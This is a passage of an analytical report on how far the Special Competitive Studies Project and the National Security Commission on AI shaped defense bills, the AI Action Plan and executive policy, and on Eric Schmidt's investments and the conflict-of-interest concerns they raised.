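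Another bill from the committee, the FIT Procurement Act, would raise the dollar limits below which agencies can use simpler buying rules. *Two Bipartisan Subramanyam Bills*, from the office of Rep. Subramanyam, its cosponsor, publicized the bill while it was waiting for a House vote. Senators Gary Peters and Ted Cruz had introduced a bill of the same name in 2024, a year before Bajraktari testified. All of this reflects general agreement, as contractors, start-ups and both parties had been complaining about procurement for years.

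### The defense acts since the commission closed

Some wording in the fiscal 2021 act can be traced to NSCAI's published drafts. Without a similar dated proposal from SCSP, the provisions below count as general agreement at most. These grades are provisional because SCSP drafts proposals and may have sent some to committee staff without publishing them.

Bennet planned to push for the Office of Global Competition Analysis in the fiscal 2023 intelligence bill, which Congress passed as part of that year's defense act. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that lawmakers took a "significant interest" that year in how the intelligence agencies handled emerging technologies. They evidently left the office out, since its sponsors had to start again six months later.

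CSET's *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* lists a proposal from one chamber titled "Compliance with GAO recommendations on artificial intelligence." The title identifies the GAO, Congress's own auditor, as the source, an acknowledgment SCSP can rarely expect.

The fiscal 2025 act provided for a working group on military AI with American allies, which Mondaq's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* describes as a forum for comparing tools, sharing practices and making systems work together. This resembles the last of Bajraktari's five requests, but the act became law in December 2024, before the testimony, and closer work with allies is not a distinctive idea. The same is true of a provision expanding the Pentagon's Digital On-Demand courses, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *All AI Provisions 2025 NDAA* lists.

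#### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The fiscal 2026 act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, has nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Section 1535, which has attracted the most interest, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

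The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. It must forecast where the technology is going, assess how advanced AI would affect military operations, study what adversaries are doing, and write a policy for adopting and controlling such systems. Congress required the committee to be created by April 1, 2026, and to report by January 31, 2027. It must meet at least once a quarter and will close at the end of 2027.

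The committee in section 1535 seems like something SCSP would support, but its closest known precedent comes from NSCAI. NSCAI's 2020 draft proposed an emerging technology committee with the same two Pentagon officials among its chairs. Congress made that committee optional, but the one in section 1535 is mandatory. The resemblance is modest, because these two officials are natural choices to lead any Pentagon-wide committee, and the new committee has a different focus, AGI. SCSP's connection to section 1535 is best graded as general agreement.

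It isn't clear how much the committee has done. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the Pentagon had set it up, although the law does not require an announcement. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and its busy members may hand the work to subordinates. In March Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans, which might help keep the committee from becoming a formality.

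Another part of the act could be mistaken for a proposal made at the June 2025 hearing. Linda Miller, a witness who runs an anti-fraud technology company, urged Congress to create "regulatory sandboxes" for AI, which would suspend some rules so that agencies could try out AI projects. Six months later, section 1534 ordered a Pentagon task force to promote AI sandboxes, but these are isolated computer systems where staff can practice and test AI without affecting real operations.

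#### The fiscal 2027 bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House had passed a version by mid-October, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares it with the Senate committee's bill. No final text was evident by early December, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists none. The provisions could therefore still change or disappear.

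The Senate version has several provisions that fit Bajraktari's emphasis on adoption. In its summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee describes a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed" and a plan for private data centers on military bases. The bill would also require security standards for AI agents and a study of whether troops who rely on AI lose essential skills. By 2026 the Pentagon, its contractors and much of Congress all wanted the military to use more AI, so these provisions again reflect no more than general agreement.

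### Other groups with a claim

SCSP is one of many organizations that try to get language into the defense bill, and some publish lists of results. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* lists provisions the institute focused on during 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* praises measures on AI in logistics, security and the supply chain.

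A group that calls a provision a "priority", "focus" or "win" may have written it, lobbied for it or simply been pleased to see it. For fiscal 2027, the watchdog group POGO (2026) has taken the more useful approach of checking what became of the recommendations it had sent Congress.

The right of troops to repair their own equipment shows how several groups can claim credit for the same provision. Manufacturers often restrict access to the manuals and parts needed for repairs. Members of Congress introduced the Warrior Right to Repair Act in 2025. With Honor Action is a group that endorses bipartisan national security bills every year. The next spring, its *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) put the bill first on a list of 20 provisions for senators to submit. The Senate committee's bill would now let troops make their own repairs in urgent conditions. If that becomes law, the original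 sponsors, With Honor Action and anyone else who lobbied for it could all list it as a success.

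## Executive policy, government posts and Schmidt's interests

Influence on the executive branch is harder to trace than influence on Congress, because bills have dated drafts, named sponsors and amendments, while an agency can take an idea from a report or a phone call and publish only the final policy. At a commission event in 2021, Schmidt said that government runs from the top down, so you have to get the right words to its leaders: "either they say it, or you write it for them". The Sherbrooke Record, a Canadian newspaper, carried the remark in a 2023 Fox News article. Schmidt also mentioned a team that had worked on "the secret stuff" with similar results, so some of the commission's influence may never become public.

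### The State Department's cyber bureau

The commission may have helped to revive the State Department's stalled plan for a cyberspace bureau, but it did not start the plan, so its best-known claim about executive policy is weak. Rigler, its former spokesperson, told The Batch that the department had formed the bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But according to GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy*, an audit published that month, the department had notified Congress of its plan for a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies in June 2019. NSCAI had not yet issued its first interim report. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo approved the bureau on January 7, 2021, less than two weeks before leaving office.

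The department still had not created the bureau when the audit came out, three weeks after Pompeo approved it. The auditors had asked for the evidence behind the proposal and received briefing slides and a memo. Under the memo, the new bureau would handle security and an existing one would keep the digital economy, but it did not explain how the two would coordinate. The department replied that it had supplied appropriate material and had not had trouble coordinating so far.

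Senators Angus King and Ben Sasse and Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jim Langevin criticized the last-minute approval, according to MeriTalk's *State Must Provide Sufficient Evidence for CSET, GAO Says*. All four had served on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and Langevin was also an ally of NSCAI.

The Biden administration started again in April 2022, when the State Department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy that combined security, the digital economy and internet freedom under a Senate-confirmed ambassador. Love-Grayer (2025), in *Cyber Diplomacy*, told a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf that the bureau had about $24 million a year and 108 positions. It resembles the bureau in a January 2019 House bill much more than the one that Rigler claimed. In January 2023 the department set up a separate envoy's office, which took the lead on AI and other emerging technologies.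 NSCAI's role in these changes was limited to general agreement.

No Biden-era executive order or Pentagon reorganization appears to officially credit the commission. The Pentagon's 2022 merger of the Joint AI Center into a larger office fits the commission's wish for stronger central leadership on AI, but this similarity doesn't show that the commission influenced the merger. The clearest credit from those years came from Congress. In a letter to the secretary of defense, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) quoted a Senate committee report on the fiscal 2023 defense bill, which added $75 million "for implementing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommendations". The bill thus adopted the commission's recommendations by name, but it was only one chamber's bill and only authorized the funding.

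### The AI Action Plan

SCSP's largest claim concerns America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published on July 23, 2025. In a press release that day, SCSP (2025) said the plan's main pillars "align broadly" with its vision. In *Winning the AI Race*, an SCSP newsletter, Bajraktari went further, saying the administration's approach "aligns closely" with SCSP's recommendations, including its submission to the White House.

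SCSP was one of many organizations and people that submitted comments. The White House had asked for them in February, and NITRD, the federal office that helped collect them, published 10,068. Just Security noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Business Roundtable all sent submissions. According to the Atlantic Council, officials said they had used the comments, especially those from American industry. In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, someone who worked on the plan said that federal agencies had improved the text throughout and thanked the thousands of commenters, which is not evidence that SCSP in particular had influence.

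Others also recognized their ideas in the plan, including the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which was "heartened" to find many of its key issues there. The plan made 103 recommendations, so it was bound to overlap with almost any serious submission.

Bajraktari supports the claim mostly with older SCSP work and general positions, not wording from the submission. The grades below are based on that account and on SCSP's memos to the incoming administration. They could be higher if the submission contains closer wording.

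The closest of the three main matches is on exports. The plan told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack AI export packages", which would let a foreign buyer get chips, data centers, models and applications as a complete system from American suppliers. President Trump signed an order creating the program the same day, and Commerce launched it in October 2025, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. Bajraktari traces the idea to SCSP's September 2022 report, which called for a technology package that could compete with China's. The early date helps SCSP's case because, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) noted, the Biden administration relied heavily on restricting chip exports.

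But the substance of the new policy is its procedure, in which companies apply, Commerce selects packages, and federal lenders help finance them. Bajraktari does not say that SCSP proposed any of that. American chip and cloud companies also had an obvious interest in government help with foreign sales. The policy is therefore in general agreement with SCSP's position, and close to a matching outcome.

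The case is weaker on tracking advanced chips. One way to catch smuggling is to verify a chip's location. In one design, the chip answers a signal from a trusted server, and the delay shows the farthest away it could be, since no signal travels faster than light. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that the plan asked Commerce to look into such features with industry, and to check more often how buyers use the chips in countries where smuggling is likely.

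Others have a better claim than SCSP to the idea of tracking chips. A researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) said that he and a colleague wrote the first full report on it in 2024. A bipartisan bill to require location checks was already before Congress, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025). Some experts opposed the requirement because it would be hard to carry out and could push buyers toward foreign chips. Bajraktari says that SCSP has supported new ways of enforcing chip controls "since our inception", but this again shows general agreement on enforcement rather than a proposal to track chips.

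On regulation, the plan matches only half of what SCSP wanted. SCSP's *AI Governance* (2025), a memo written for the new president that January, combined lighter rules with a focus on the most consequential uses of AI. The administration wanted lighter rules too. It planned to look for regulations that hold AI back, weigh states' AI laws when awarding some federal money, and review Federal Trade Commission investigations that might burden AI companies. Bajraktari presents the FTC review as consistent with SCSP's call to concentrate oversight on high-consequence uses. That is a stretch, because dropping burdensome cases reduces oversight without shifting it to medicine, policing or other areas where mistakes do the most damage. The plan's testing of powerful models for security risks is closer to what SCSP had in mind.

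SCSP also got little of what it wanted on AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), another of SCSP's January memos, called for "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. IST thought the plan had missed an opportunity to prepare for AGI. In the newsletter, Bajraktari repeated SCSP's view that a national plan should culminate in AGI, but did not mention this gap. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI.

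#### After the plan

Some later decisions went against SCSP. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. That seems to conflict with SCSP's aim of keeping rivals from gaining any technological advantage. The retreat was only partial, however. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the administration had yet to make major changes to the chip controls it inherited from President Biden. The new fee on H-1B visas also went against SCSP's advice.

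The audit found that by August 27, 2026, the administration had completed a public step on seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work continued on nine, and the other 33 could not be verified from public information. A "completed" step may be no more than an agency publishing a document. On exports, Commerce had received 78 applications but had not publicly named any chosen packages. The NAIRR pilot had more visible results, having helped over 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

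In March 2026, the administration sent Congress a national AI policy framework. Two presidential memoranda that year dealt with access to advanced models, secure computing and cloud security. There is no obvious public sign that SCSP shaped these policies, although private advice might not leave one.

### People in office and the AI+ Expo

An organization can also influence policy when its members take government jobs. Jason Matheny, an NSCAI commissioner, took a senior post on technology and national security in the Biden White House in March 2021, the month the commission delivered its final report. He was well placed to carry out its recommendations, but he had also run the intelligence agencies' research arm and founded a think tank on emerging technology, so the White House had good reason to hire him anyway. He left in 2022 to run the RAND Corporation.

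In 2022 Craig Martell became the Pentagon's first permanent chief digital and AI officer. At a technology event that year, he said that Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, had asked for his help to work out what kind of person should have the job. About two weeks after that request, the deputy secretary of defense emailed to ask him to apply. Martell said he was "pretty sure the whole thing was set up to be a covert interview", according to the Sherbrooke Record article. Schmidt Futures denied any part in the Pentagon's hiring. Martell was guessing about the motive, but the timing makes it likely that someone passed on his name. If so, the influence was Schmidt's, since SCSP does not appear in the story.

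The same caution applies to the White House science office. Winters, citing Politico, recounted that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid some of the office's staff under Biden. The money helped fund fellowships that let agencies borrow outside experts temporarily. Schmidt Futures replied that it was one of many donors and that the office had been "chronically underfunded". The office's former general counsel filed a whistleblower complaint about the potential conflicts of interest.

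In *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus* (December 2022), the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows whom a program backed by Schmidt had placed in federal agencies, and accused him of installing "allies". But it showed close ties to Schmidt for only about five of them. Most of the others simply worked on subjects in which he had investments, such as clean energy, and this is weak evidence because he invests in so many industries.

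SCSP had a more direct connection through its president, Bajraktari, who joined the Commerce Department's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee while running SCSP. This gave him a formal role in advising the government, though only as one of many members.

Since 2024 SCSP has also held the AI+ Expo, a large conference and trade fair in Washington. Officials and members of Congress speak there, and federal agencies have booths near those of technology companies and defense contractors. In a day or two, a company can meet the people who write requirements, buy software and draft legislation. SCSP chooses the themes and many of the speakers, so it can keep a subject in front of officials without making a specific request. The expo is probably a good way to build relationships, but a speaker list doesn't show which conversations changed a policy.

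### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt was investing in AI companies while he chaired a commission that urged the government to spend far more on AI. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and connected entities had made more than 50 AI investments during the chairmanship. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* later put the total at 57 or more for Schmidt's venture funds and others in which he had a stake. These totals give little indication of how much money was involved or how far Schmidt controlled it.

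A few individual cases are more troubling than the totals. The commission's final report named the robotics start-up Covariant among the companies that could "win the market" for the next wave of industrial software. According to the Sherbrooke Record article, Schmidt had invested in Radical Ventures, a fund that backed Covariant.

The final report also recommended a public-private investment consortium modeled on the CIA-backed In-Q-Tel. Within months, several of Schmidt's associates had formed America's Frontier Fund, which planned to invest private and government money in microelectronics, AI and advanced networks. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending* (May 2022) found a draft press release that listed Schmidt among the fund's board members and main funders, though the fund's website did not list him as a director. Gilman Louie, a commissioner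 who had helped to recommend such a fund, became its chief executive. His appointment was not necessarily corrupt, since he had been In-Q-Tel's first chief executive and was an obvious candidate, but it is the sort of outcome that conflict-of-interest rules exist to prevent.

Warren raised the matter in her December 13, 2022, letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, which covered both the commission and the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group that Schmidt had also chaired. She wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies, and that the commission's recommendations could direct public money to them. One of the companies was Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military and had won an Air Force contract worth "up to $950 million". The Air Force gave that ceiling to dozens of companies, and Rebellion was not sure to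 receive the money.

Warren asked ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received any waivers from the ethics rules and whether the Pentagon knew about his personal stake in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. No reply appears to have been published.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had raised similar concerns that April. Winters, its lawyer, reported that Schmidt had given the government a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than those of the other commissioners, and that the government had withheld all of it from EPIC. Readers of the commission's report therefore had no way to compare its advice with its chairman's holdings.

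#### Legal, but wrong?

Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that the arrangement was "absolutely a conflict of interest". He also called it "technically legal", but "not the right thing to do". The law's definition of a conflict probably helps explain how the arrangement could be legal. Federal employees, including temporary advisers, commit a crime if they take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. A contract or a rule for one industry can qualify, but broad policy advice generally does not. A commissioner with shares in an AI company could therefore recommend billions for AI research, but could not help choose that company for a contract.

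Schmidt's side has answered only some of the criticism. A person familiar with his thinking told CNBC that he would give all net profits from First Spark, one of his investment funds, to charity. When the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a long report on his network in 2023, a source close to Schmidt dismissed it with a vulgar pun on the group's name, and his spokesman declined to comment. Fox News covered the report in an article unfriendly to Schmidt, but found no indication that he had broken the law or ethics rules, or had profited directly from his government work.

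Congress does not seem to have been very concerned. In January 2023, a month after Warren's letter, Schmidt received a seat on a new national commission on biotechnology, another field in which he invests. Shaub complained that Congress had set up the commission "without adequate safeguards against conflicts of interest".

Schmidt made a public disclosure when he testified for SCSP before the House committee on competition with China. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (May 2023), he reported "numerous investments", some of them passive stakes in funds managed by others. He named four companies in which he had a role: Hillspire (his family office), SandboxAQ, Civis Analytics and Rebellion Defense. He also stated that neither he nor SCSP had received federal grants or contracts related to the hearing.

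The form covers positions of responsibility, such as directorships, but does not require witnesses to list their investments. Its question about federal contracts covers only the witness and the organization the witness represents, so Schmidt did not have to report contracts held by Rebellion Defense. He answered the questions, but committee members could not have worked out from the form what he stood to gain.

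This evidence shows that Schmidt had a financial reason to want more government spending on AI and light regulation, but not that money motivated him. He was already worth about $20 billion, and few of the commission's small proposals on hiring and training could have made much difference to that. In 2019, while Schmidt was warning about China's use of AI, his private foundation put $17 million into an investment with ties to China's AI industry, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. Critics can fairly call this hypocritical, but it weakens the theory that he talked up the Chinese threat to enrich himself, because a real break between the two countries' technology industries could have hurt that investment.

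Advice from people with a conflict of interest can still be right. Plenty of people with no stake in AI companies also wanted more public research and American chip factories. The advice deserves more suspicion where it depended on judgment and outsiders could not easily check it, such as on how much money AI needed or how little regulation it could safely have. Winters's most substantial complaint concerned advice of this kind. EPIC had urged the commission to recommend binding limits on AI use, and Winters thought the final report praised privacy and accountability without recommending specific protections to Congress. A commission with fewer technology executives might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have been easier to believe that it had considered the alternative fairly.
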